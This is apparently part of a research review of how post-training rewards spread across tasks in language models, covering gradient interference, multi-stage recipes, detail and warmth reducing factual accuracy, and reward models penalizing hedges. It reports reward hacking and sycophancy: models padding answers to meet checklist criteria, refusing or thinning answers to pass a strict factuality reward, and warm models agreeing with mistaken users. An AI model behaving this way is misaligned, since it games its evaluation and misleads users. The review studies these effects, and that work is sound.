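*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) used a similar mixture of 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 open-ended ones, and varied only the reward on the open-ended half. With a reward based on reference answers, the model averaged 51.9 on mathematics and 30.7 on open-ended tasks. With a reward model, it averaged 50.4 and 28.2. Training on 10,000 open-ended prompts with the reference-based reward gave 49.8 and 31.1, so replacing half of them with mathematics lowered the open-ended average by only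 0.4 points.

Order matters when training happens in stages. Yin and colleagues trained a model on chat and then on mathematics with a verifier, and the second stage lowered its AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%. The verifier neither penalized good conversation nor helped preserve it. The model still scored far above the 29.9% reached with mathematics training alone, so it had lost only part of what it had learned. The loss may depend on the model. In an earlier version of the paper, later mathematics training lowered the AlpacaEval score of Qwen2.5-3B from 35.7% to 29.8% but raised that of a Llama model from 31.5% to 33.9%.

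### How training on one task interferes with another

The overlap between gradients that can carry a habit to other prompts can also work against a task. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two tasks, the directions in which each would move the weights to increase its own reward. If one small step follows their sum, the change in the first task's reward is approximately

η · ( |g₁|² + ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ )

where η is the learning rate. The first term is the task's own progress and the second is the effect of the other task. If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, the second term is negative. The first task gets worse when that term outweighs its own progress.

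A task with large gradients can make another task worse even if the conflict between them is mild. Suppose the cosine between their gradients, g₁ and g₂, is −0.3. If the gradients are equally long, the first task still makes 70% of the progress it would have made from its own gradient. If g₂ is 5.7 times as long as g₁, that fraction becomes 1 − 5.7 × 0.3 = −0.71, so the first task gets worse.

Gradient differences that large do occur between tasks. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on mixtures of tasks with verifiable rewards, drawing equally from each task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for programming as for competition mathematics. In a mixture of mathematics tasks, it was up to 33 times as large for basic arithmetic as for harder problems, so the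 gradient itself was up to about 5.7 times as long.

The tasks with large gradients were often not the ones with the most left to learn. Programming improved among the least, and arithmetic dominated the updates long after it had stopped improving much. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. They showed that some tasks dominate training, but not that the tasks conflict, because they measured the size of the gradients and not the angles between them.

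The scale of the reward can create a similar imbalance. Suppose a reward model's scores for chat answers typically differ from the expected score by 5 points, while a verifier that accepts half of the mathematics answers gives rewards that differ from the expected reward by 0.5. Under PPO, a typical chat answer then gets ten times the weight of a mathematics answer. Yin and colleagues divided the chat scores by 20 to balance the rewards. In this invented example, that would reduce the 5 points to 0.25 and give a mathematics answer twice the weight of a typical chat answer.

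GRPO largely avoids this problem by dividing each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. But this also removes the difference between a large lead and a trivial one. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one of 16 answers to a prompt scores higher than the rest. That answer gets an advantage of +3.75 whether it leads by a full point or a tenth of a point. When they trained a search agent with a noisy judge, leaving out the division gave better results at every matched evaluation.

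The same arithmetic could amplify a preference for style. If all 16 answers to a factual question are correct and one scores a tenth of a point higher for its headings, GRPO reinforces that answer as strongly as the only correct solution to a hard problem. A common reward scale also doesn't give tasks equal influence, since Wu and colleagues found their imbalances while using GRPO.

### Evidence from full training recipes

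Companies that publish their training recipes describe interference in larger models trained in many more stages. Their reports rarely include controls, but they cover combinations of tasks that smaller experiments leave out.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained models at NVIDIA on one domain at a time. The first stage used a reward model on general requests. Later stages rewarded the models for following explicit instructions, solving mathematics problems, writing programs and repairing software. The scores below are for their eight-billion-parameter model that always reasons before answering.

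| After training on | ArenaHard (chat) | IFEval (explicit instructions) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench v5 (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 59.6 |
| General requests, reward model | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 70.3 |
| Explicit instructions | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 71.2 |
| Programming | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 74.3 |
| Software repair | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 74.5 |

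The reward-model stage raised the coding score by almost 11 points and the mathematics score by 3.5, although the team had removed mathematics and competitive programming from its prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain largely to a change in style rather than skill, because the model's reasoning became less repetitive and verbose. The reward model normally judged only the final answer. If the model had not finished reasoning within about 12,000 tokens, the reward model received the unfinished text and usually gave it a low score. This favored shorter reasoning on general requests, and the model then reasoned more briefly in mathematics and code too.

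If that explanation is right, a habit of length spread from chat to mathematics, which should hardly happen under the fourth view. The result need not contradict the answer lengths that Yin and colleagues measured, because a model may reason in much the same way before any answer but adapt the answer itself to the request. Without a comparison run that had no pressure on length, though, one can't tell how much of the gain came from shorter reasoning.

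The same stage lowered the score for following explicit instructions by 20.8 points. To explain the drop, Wang and colleagues point to overlap between the training and test prompts, and to a reward model that gave higher scores to qualities people like even when those qualities conflicted with a strict instruction. This explanation fits the shared-reward view better than policy transfer, since the reward itself favored the wrong behavior on similar prompts.

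Training on explicit instructions repaired the damage but lowered scores by 3.6 points on chat and 2.8 on mathematics. In early experiments, using a verifier alone harmed chat more, because a badly written summary could earn full marks for staying under 300 words. The team therefore scored answers 0 if they broke an instruction, and otherwise 1 plus a quality score between 0 and 1.

Each later stage changed the chat score by at most 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier behavior survives because the model keeps producing its own training answers and because most of the rewards favor the same qualities in an answer. They expect forgetting when rewards conflict sharply on similar prompts, such as when one favors concise answers and another favors detailed steps. By this reasoning, style is more vulnerable to interference than skill, because correctness is better in every domain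 while the best length varies.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed part of this order in NVIDIA's next recipe, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. They trained on explicit instructions first and used the reward model later, because they found that the new reward-model stage had little effect on instruction following. The new reward model generated reasoning about pairs of answers before scoring them. The stage also ran for about 30 steps instead of 800 and included a KL penalty. Any of these changes could have reduced the conflict, so the 20-point loss in the earlier recipe was not an inevitable result of training for chat.

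Yang and colleagues trained domains together only where they saw no interference. Training on science questions, tool use and structured output in one stage caused no loss on their benchmarks, but adding other domains to the long-document stage hurt unrelated benchmarks. Some stages with verifiable rewards also shortened the model's reasoning and could make it worse at mathematics. To restore lost abilities, the team trained the model to match the best earlier checkpoint in each domain. For mathematics, that checkpoint came from before any reinforcement learning, so the early stages apparently brought no lasting gain in mathematical skill.

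*Rufus-Air*, a recipe from Amazon, shows how much the choice of prompts can matter under one reward model. Chang and colleagues trained a model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. They put rewards that are hard to exploit near the beginning and the reward model at the end, so the policy had less time to learn to exploit it. Before that last stage, the model won 83.1% of comparisons on hard prompts but only 38.6% on creative writing. The developer's own version of the same base model scored 55.0% and 60.3%, respectively. Long training on reasoning, code and tools had made the model good at hard problems but not at creative writing, as the fourth view would predict, though the two versions differ in many other ways.

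For the last stage, Chang and colleagues tried several sets of prompts with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model that led *RMGAP*'s paired comparisons. Training on unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts made coding and instruction following noticeably worse. Training on prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, made scientific reasoning and instruction following worse, while the reward rose only slowly. They concluded that the reward model could not score such varied requests reliably, but they give no figures for the losses from either dataset. After they removed HH-RLHF examples with missing or degenerate answers, training on the remaining 75,815 prompts raised the creative-writing score to 53.0%, and the instruction-following and mathematics scores they monitored moved by at most 1.3 points.

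These results don't fully fit the view that skills spread widely but style stays close to what was rewarded. Training on the wrong prompts with a reward model can damage skills on other tasks, and rewarding correct outcomes can change style. Chang and colleagues observed that final answers grew longer over SFT and the outcome-based stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. In the instruction-following stage, they also tried rewarding optional content, with around ten criteria per prompt. The model began to write long, redundant answers to satisfy as many criteria as possible.

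The reward-model stage of *Rufus-Air* excluded all instruction-following and agentic prompts because the reward model was unreliable at checking whether an answer met complex requirements. Any change in how the model writes during agentic tasks after that stage would therefore have to come from transfer or general damage. The published agentic scores mostly measure task completion, so they cannot be used to check whether the model's reports to users became longer.

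## Elaboration and warmth on factual prompts

In several experiments, answers to factual questions became less accurate after training made them longer or friendlier. The experiments used different kinds of training, which limits what we can learn from them about preference training. The elaboration experiments trained models with rewards or preference pairs, while nearly all the warmth experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitated warm answers without any reward. Only one small run rewarded warmth.

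### How a reward for detail adds false claims

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of the problem in *FLAME*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers, had the model grade its own answers on how well they followed instructions, and trained it with DPO on the best and worst. They used the same grader for every kind of request, from a brief history of coffee to a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The grader favored long, detailed answers, as many reward models do, and the model's answers on a general chat benchmark became 64% longer.

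When the team asked for biographies, the average number of correct facts rose from 21.1 to 24.6, and the average number of false ones rose from 26.8 to 35.0. About 30% of the added claims were true, compared with 44% of the claims in the earlier biographies.

The same training did less harm on other questions. On fact-seeking requests from AlpacaEval, the model added 6.2 correct facts and 5.6 false ones per answer. On FAVA, a set of questions that call for specific knowledge, it added 6.9 correct facts and only one false one. Some of the biographies were of obscure people, about whom the model presumably had little information. More detail therefore seems to do the most harm when the model has few correct facts left to add.

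Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this idea without training anything. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same people at lengths from 100 to 500 words and checked every claim against Wikipedia and, where that failed, a Google search. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, about 10.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words were wrong, nearly twice the 5.5% error rate of the short version. The longer biography would also contain almost nine times as many errors, which matters more to someone who relies on all of it.

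Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations for the decline and found support for one, that the model was running out of facts it had learned well. Accuracy fell faster when the model stayed on one topic than when it moved among several. Early errors did not appear to cause later ones, since the rest of the text was about as accurate after a false opening sentence as after a correct one (91.2% against 90.8%). The amount of text already written made no difference either. Rewarding detail could therefore lower accuracy without teaching a model to invent things, if it leads the model to keep writing after its reliable knowledge has run out.

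Lin and colleagues responded by treating fact-seeking prompts separately. They used their fine-tuned model to identify the instructions that need a factual answer. For these, they replaced the human-written examples with answers from the original pretrained model, so that fine-tuning would not teach the model to state facts it had not learned in pretraining. They also added preference pairs in which the preferred answer had a larger share of correct facts. Other instructions kept the ordinary training. The new model's biographies had 25.9 correct facts and 28.5 false ones, which was slightly more correct facts than the standard model produced and far fewer false ones. The new model also won 51.2% of comparisons with the standard model on general requests.

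The sorting step protected helpfulness more than accuracy. In one comparison, Lin and colleagues applied the factual pairs to every instruction instead of only to factual instructions. False facts per biography fell from 30.3 to 25.3, but the win rate on general requests also fell, from 51.7% to 46.8%.

*FLAME* fits the shared-reward view well, because the grader preferred detail on factual prompts too.

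### Rewarding content with and without a check on facts

*FLAME* changed both the example answers and the preference pairs in its final model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed only the reward in *From Refuse to Richness*. They trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with GRPO on 4,000 prompts. Half were questions about a supplied document, and half were general requests from WildChat, a varied collection of chatbot conversations. For each prompt, other language models wrote a checklist of points that a full answer must or could include.

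The rewards combined up to three main signals:

- Grounding is 1 if the document, or reliable world knowledge where there is no document, supports every factual sentence. Otherwise it is 0.
- Coverage runs from 0 to 1. Required points on the checklist earn up to 0.8, and optional points count only once the answer has covered all the required ones.
- Relevance is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one that the untrained model wrote.

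One reward also gave credit for the number of supported sentences, whatever they were about. The table shows each result for Qwen first and DeepSeek second. The grounding, coverage and sentence figures are averages over four factual benchmarks, which cover questions about documents, open knowledge questions, and biographies written with and without a source text.

| Reward | Fully grounded answers (%) | Checklist coverage (%) | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing win rate (%) |
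|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4 / 20.6 | 45.9 / 36.4 | 16.0 / 19.4 | 20.8 / 4.6 |
| Grounding only | 41.2 / 51.2 | 33.4 / 16.3 | 11.7 / 8.6 | 10.8 / 1.6 |
| Grounding, supported sentences, relevance | 30.8 / 49.6 | 41.8 / 22.3 | 19.9 / 8.9 | 20.6 / 2.4 |
| Grounding and coverage | 25.8 / 49.9 | 48.0 / 45.7 | 23.0 / 17.3 | 18.0 / 2.8 |
| Grounding, coverage, relevance | 27.3 / 38.2 | 49.9 / 46.1 | 24.9 / 17.8 | 29.2 / 5.8 |
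| Coverage only | 9.7 / 14.9 | 54.6 / 52.8 | 36.0 / 34.5 | 37.6 / 5.6 |

When the reward counted content but not grounding, the share of fully grounded answers fell by more than half for Qwen and by about a quarter for DeepSeek. Both models covered more of the checklist and wrote around twice as many factual sentences.

The drop in grounding may be less serious than it looks, because one unsupported sentence fails an answer and longer answers have more chances to fail. On the benchmark of questions about documents, Qwen's answers initially averaged about 9.5 factual sentences, and 44% were fully grounded. After training for coverage alone, they averaged about 28 sentences, and 25% were fully grounded. If each sentence had kept the same independent chance of being supported, only about 8% of the longer answers would have been fully grounded. This calculation is rough because errors tend to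 cluster in particular answers, but it gives no sign that individual sentences became less reliable. Wang and colleagues also observed that the share of supported claims changed much less during Qwen's training than grounding or coverage did.

Detail and accuracy can improve together if the reward also checks the facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fact-seeking questions with the reward

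F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · R

where T is the number of claims in an answer and F is the number that a web search supports. R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and λ and μ set the weights. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. The starting model averaged 23.5 supported claims per answer and 22.1 unsupported ones. With a small weight on detail and none on R, training changed these to 38.3 and 10.5.

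But Chen and colleagues found that many of the extra facts in the model's answers were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave his profession and then many correct facts about immigration law. A separate judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's only 36.9% of the time. With R included, the win rate rose to 51.8%, and answers averaged 32.8 supported claims and 12.8 unsupported ones. These figures come from automatic checkers, and the team did not verify them with human readers.

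### When a strict factual reward thins out the answers

*From Refuse to Richness* also shows the reverse effect. Under the reward for grounding alone, Qwen's creative-writing win rate fell from 20.8% to 10.8%. DeepSeek's figures are less certain because the paper gives two versions. The discussion reports a fall from 3.1% to 0.8% and attributes it to the reward that also counted supported sentences and relevance. The results table shows a fall from 4.6% to 2.4% under that reward and to 1.6% under grounding alone. Both versions show a decline, but DeepSeek's win rate started below 5% and had little room to fall, so Qwen's result is better evidence. It also agrees with the drop in creative writing that Yu and colleagues saw when they rewarded only faithfulness in the same Qwen base model.

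A model can avoid unsupported sentences by writing fewer sentences. In early DeepSeek runs with the grounding reward, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short ones. The same group had seen this problem earlier in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where they rewarded answers in which every claim was correct, with a smaller penalty for thin content. On questions about documents, the share of MiMo-7B's answers with no incorrect claims rose from 35.0% to 79.4%, while the average number of claims fell from 14.2 to 5.4. A Qwen model trained the same way refused about 30% of requests on a hard biography test, and the scoring counted a refusal with no claims as correct.

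Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding factual accuracy alone, yet their model's answers became more detailed. The form of the reward may explain the difference. Suppose each claim has a 97% chance of being correct. An all-or-nothing test favors short answers, because an answer with five claims passes 86% of the time and one with thirty passes only 40% of the time. The term F / (T + 1) favors longer answers, because the five-claim answer averages 0.81 and the thirty-claim answer 0.94.

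Some of the caution behind the loss in creative writing may have come from rewards on creative requests during training, rather than transferring from factual prompts. Wang and colleagues treat creative writing as outside the training distribution, but half of their training prompts were general chatbot requests, and they do not report how many of these asked for stories or other creative work. The gain under the coverage reward may also have come partly from such requests. In both models, the number of factual sentences and the creative-writing win rate fell together under the reward for grounding alone and rose together under the reward for coverage alone. A shared feature that controls length could explain this pattern, but Wang and colleagues do not report how long the creative answers were.

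In all these experiments on elaboration, the training favored or discouraged detail directly on factual prompts. They measure the drawbacks of detail once a model has learned it, but they cannot show whether rewarding detail only in stories would have had the same drawbacks. The storytelling experiment by Yu and colleagues is still the closest test of that.

### Warmth learned by imitation

Warmth is a better test of whether style alone can damage accuracy, because a friendly answer needn't contain more claims than a neutral one. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the 3,667 ChatGPT answers in 1,617 real user conversations to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. They then fine-tuned five models to imitate the rewritten answers: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small,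 Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o.

A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. It explains that GPT-4o rewrote the answers, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy, and that the authors compared a sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals. The conversations were spread evenly over six kinds of request, including factual and creative ones. The models were therefore trained on warm answers to factual questions, so their warmth on such questions is unsurprising, but the errors that came with it still need explaining.

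Both versions report in their summaries that warmth raised error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.43 points. It was 8.6 points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 4.9 on trivia, with a similar increase on a test of conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The average increase rose to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," and 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

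Elaboration cannot explain these errors, because the warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals, averaging 734 characters instead of 877. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and accommodation go together in human writing, since people often soften hard truths to spare feelings. A model that learns a warm tone may also learn to accommodate users. This explanation is a version of the view that training shapes a general character, and it fits the finding that the effects were larger when users were sad or mistaken.

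To check whether fine-tuning itself had raised error rates, the team rewrote the same conversations in a cold style, direct and free of emotion, and trained models on those. They did this with two models in the 2025 version and three in the *Nature* version. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They were always lower than the warm models' rates, and in the *Nature* version the difference was significant in 79% of the conditions.

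This is good evidence that the style of the answers mattered, but it is less clear that warmth was the reason. Ibrahim and colleagues now acknowledge that warm and cold answers may differ in other ways too. For instance, the cold instructions asked for concise answers. The match was also imperfect for GPT-4o, because the cold copy needed a lower learning rate to keep training stable and so may have had less opportunity to change. The team did not train a cold copy of Llama-8B, the smallest model, so general damage remains possible there. It was the only model whose score on a broad test of knowledge fell noticeably after warmth training, by 8.6 points.

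### Distribution shift as a rival explanation

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the decline comes from the training data itself. The training conversations mostly have several turns, while the tests mostly consist of single questions. Because of this distribution shift, a model that adapts to the conversations may get worse at the tests even if nobody changes the tone of the answers.

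They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations, about ten times its original size, and fine-tuned three models with around eight billion parameters each. They trained one copy of each model on ChatGPT's original answers, another on warm rewrites, and a third on "adaptive" rewrites, whose tone was chosen to suit the request. The copy trained on the original answers is the control that Ibrahim and colleagues had lacked. Each cell below gives the score before training, after training on the original answers, and after training on the warm rewrites. Higher scores are better.

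| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.39 / 0.25 / 0.41 | 0.83 / 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.55 / 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.74 / 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.66 / 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.35 / 0.44 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.59 / 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.58 / 0.59 |
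| MASK (honesty) | 0.50 / 0.34 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.42 / 0.57 |

Training on the original answers lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 0.14 and its TruthfulQA score by 0.09. The last four tests are versions of those Ibrahim and colleagues used, and they allow twelve comparisons between the warm copy and the control. The warm copy scored lower in four, higher in seven and the same in one. If warmth were the main cause of the losses in this experiment, the warm copy should have scored lower in most of the comparisons.

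*FLAME* provides independent evidence that imitating unfamiliar text can lower accuracy. In a pilot study with the smaller Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues let the model consult retrieved documents, which raised the accuracy of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained one copy of the model on these biographies and another on biographies the model had written without documents. When tested without documents, the first copy was 35.7% accurate and the second 37.9%. The first copy presumably did worse because its training examples taught it to state the kinds of detail it had no way of knowing.

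Distribution shift therefore does cause errors, and comparing a warm model with its untrained original cannot rule it out. But Shi and colleagues may have produced more of it than the earlier study did. They trained their models for roughly 500 updates, compared with about 200 for the earlier study's open models, and at twice the learning rate. DeepSeek's GSM8K score fell by 0.27 even in the control, whereas all five of the earlier warm models had kept their arithmetic accuracy. The control also differs from the warm data in more than tone, because ChatGPT wrote the original answers in or before 2023 and rewriting them with a newer model could have improved their content.

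The arithmetic result for Llama is also hard to interpret because the model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Before any fine-tuning, its GSM8K score rose from 0.39 to 0.65 when Shi and colleagues replaced a prompt asking for direct, concise answers with a long one asking for warmth. They suggest that the longer instructions helped the model organize its reasoning. Changes in the score may therefore reflect whether the model works through a problem more than how fine-tuning affected its ability.

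The prompting experiments are also some of the best evidence that distribution shift is not a complete explanation, since a prompt doesn't change the weights. The same warm prompt lowered Llama's score on TruthfulQA from 0.74 to 0.58 and on MedQA from 0.55 to 0.43. Another prompt, which limited warmth to emotional situations and told the model never to agree with incorrect claims, raised the TruthfulQA score to 0.80. Indiscriminate warmth can evidently lower scores without fine-tuning, although the effects were uneven. Llama's trivia score rose slightly under the warm prompt, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.73 to 0.62.

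### Warmth when the training data match the tests

Shi and colleagues designed their next experiment to reduce the mismatch. They took 4,803 prompts from ten datasets chosen to match the abilities they were testing, and had GPT-4o answer each one twice. One set of answers was warm throughout. The other was direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional on medical and safety questions, and warm only for people seeking emotional support. Most of the earlier losses shrank or disappeared. Training on the uniformly warm answers lowered Llama's GSM8K score by only 0.01 and did not change its TruthfulQA score.

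Honesty was the exception. MASK checks whether a model under pressure, such as a request for an article proving that the Moon landing was a hoax, contradicts what it states as its belief when asked neutrally. Uniform warmth scored below adaptive tone in all three model families:

| Model | Before training | Uniform warmth | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
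| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Training with uniform warmth also produced lower scores than the untrained model's each time. The test has only 125 questions, so the gap between the two DeepSeek copies could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the larger gap for Qwen. The paper's title implies that empathy is not to blame, but these results don't establish that, because warm training was still associated with lower honesty after the mismatch in the data was reduced.

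The experiment doesn't prove that warmth was the cause, because it had no copy trained on the same prompts in a neutral tone. The adaptive copies were also trained to correct mistaken users, with about 15% of their examples written in a firm tone. That training, rather than the absence of warmth elsewhere, may have made them more honest. In the earlier experiment on the larger dataset, which had a neutral control, the warm copies scored higher on MASK than the control in all three families.

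On TruthfulQA and MedQA, uniform warmth did as well as adaptive tone or better in every model family. Shi and colleagues ran both as multiple-choice tests, which leave little room for softening an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues also found little change in most models on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The two studies' findings agree more than their titles suggest, since neither gives much reason to think that warmth erases knowledge. The task-aligned runs add to the suspicion that warmth changes what a model does when the truth is unwelcome.

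The studies differ more on emotional users. Shi and colleagues added sentences expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to 1,664 questions and tested two of the base models and their task-aligned copies. Scores on MASK rose in all six cases. On trivia, the warm Llama lost 0.05 when emotion was present and the Llama without warmth training lost 0.04, so warmth training hardly made it more sensitive to emotion. This is some evidence against a general rule that warm models do worse with sad users. But these models were trained on different data, and the questions did not combine a user's distress with that user's own mistaken belief about the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues found a gap of 12.1 points when the two were combined.

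### Warmth as a reward

All the warm models described so far learned by imitation. In one run, Shi and colleagues also rewarded empathy directly, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 messages from people describing emotional situations. A judge model scored whether each response showed understanding of the person's feelings, was warm and met an unstated need. The reward combined these scores with a smaller one for general quality, which included accuracy, and a penalty for very long answers. The judge had no reference answers to check facts against.

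After 500 steps, the model's empathy score on a counseling test had risen from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its trivia score had fallen from 0.35 to 0.29 and its MASK score from 0.26 to 0.20. Its scores stayed at 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.77 on TruthfulQA, and rose from 0.61 to 0.63 on MedQA. Its score for resisting agreement with the user's opinions, already very low, fell from 0.036 to 0.031.

This run tests policy transfer more directly than the imitation experiments do, because the training prompts were emotional messages and the reward never applied to trivia questions. The stable scores on arithmetic and medical questions are also evidence against broad damage to the model. But the losses are small, about 30 of 500 trivia questions and seven or eight of 125 honesty questions, and they come from a single run of one model.

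The drop in the trivia score may also come from how the model phrases its answers. The test accepts only answers that match the reference wording after minor normalization, and Shi and colleagues note elsewhere that paraphrasing can lower the score even when the meaning is close. A model that has learned to answer more conversationally could therefore lose points without forgetting anything. Regrading the same replies for meaning would be an easy way to check this. If some loss remained, testing whether rewarding empathy caused it would require a second copy trained on the same messages with a reward that ignores empathy, like the helpfulness control that Jagadeesh and colleagues used for beneficial traits.

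## Confidence and specificity

Confident wording makes an error harder for a reader to notice. Preference training could make models sound more certain in the same way it makes them wordier, if people or reward models prefer answers that sound sure.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model answers ten questions with a stated confidence of 90% on each and gets six right. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points. To measure calibration over a whole test, researchers usually group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. This average is the expected calibration error, which is 0.30 in the example.

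Stated confidence can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If a model gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but a reader can't tell which answers to trust. AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and this model would score 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Most answers don't give their confidence as a percentage, so readers have to judge it from the wording. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging distinguished right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56). When a question left out what it referred to, only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or pointed out the gap.

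Specificity means giving exact figures, names or sources. It helps a story, because a ferry that leaves at 4:15 is easier to picture than one that leaves in the afternoon, and no reader will rely on the time. In a travel answer, an invented departure time is an error, and its precision suggests that someone looked it up. A specific answer can therefore sound confident even if it doesn't mention certainty.

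It is unclear whether reward models favor specific answers. The ones Bharadwaj and colleagues tested scored vague answers more favorably than people did, possibly because raters penalize broad statements less, as these are harder to prove wrong. But the comparisons mostly used researchers' questions about language processing, and the vague answers made many broad claims while the alternatives made only a few concrete ones. The reward models may have scored the vague answers higher because they covered more points. The experiment also did not compare true details with invented ones, the comparison that matters for factual answers.

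### How reward models score a hedge

The evidence on confident wording is more consistent. An early study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), examined the preference datasets behind an open reward model from OpenAssistant. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose texts with explicit claims of certainty, such as "I'm sure", slightly less often than plain ones. The reward model's scores followed the same order for openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, those that claimed certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86.

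Penalizing hedges in preference training is enough to make a model sound certain. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants saw only the opening of an answer and decided whether to rely on it. When the opening expressed neither doubt nor certainty, they relied on it nearly 90% of the time, about as often as when it claimed certainty.

These data cannot show that raters rejected answers because of the hedges. Writers may hedge more when they know less, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. The reward model scored openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them, which is an unusual input.

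Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models respond to stated confidence when the answer stays the same. To answers from RewardBench, they added a line giving a random confidence score, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10, and they explained the scale in the prompt. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence version of an answer, even when the benchmark marked that answer as worse.

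The newest measurements find this preference in stronger reward models too, though it weakens in some cases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. They wrote each answer in two ways, one beginning "The answer is ..." and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and measured how often the models scored a correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered this rate by an average of 22.6 points.

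The table also shows how often each model preferred the direct version of a correct answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last two columns separate the questions where the reward model could identify the correct answer from those where it could not.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Loss after correction (points) | Prefers direct wording when it knows the answer (%) | Prefers direct wording when it does not (%) |
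|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 64.1 | 48.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 95.8 | 82.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 99.7 | 98.6 |

DeBERTa, the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study of hedges, lost the least accuracy, but it often scored close to chance and so had less to lose. Its smaller drop therefore doesn't mean that newer reward models penalize hedges more.

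The Skywork models preferred direct answers almost as strongly on MMLU questions they got wrong as on those they got right, which suggests that the preference depended little on whether they had the right answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B was a partial exception. On PlausibleQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, it preferred the direct version 84.6% of the time on questions it answered correctly and 23.5% on those it got wrong. It also preferred a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one in 62.6% of cases. A reward model can therefore learn to favor hedging where it is appropriate, although most of those tested had not.

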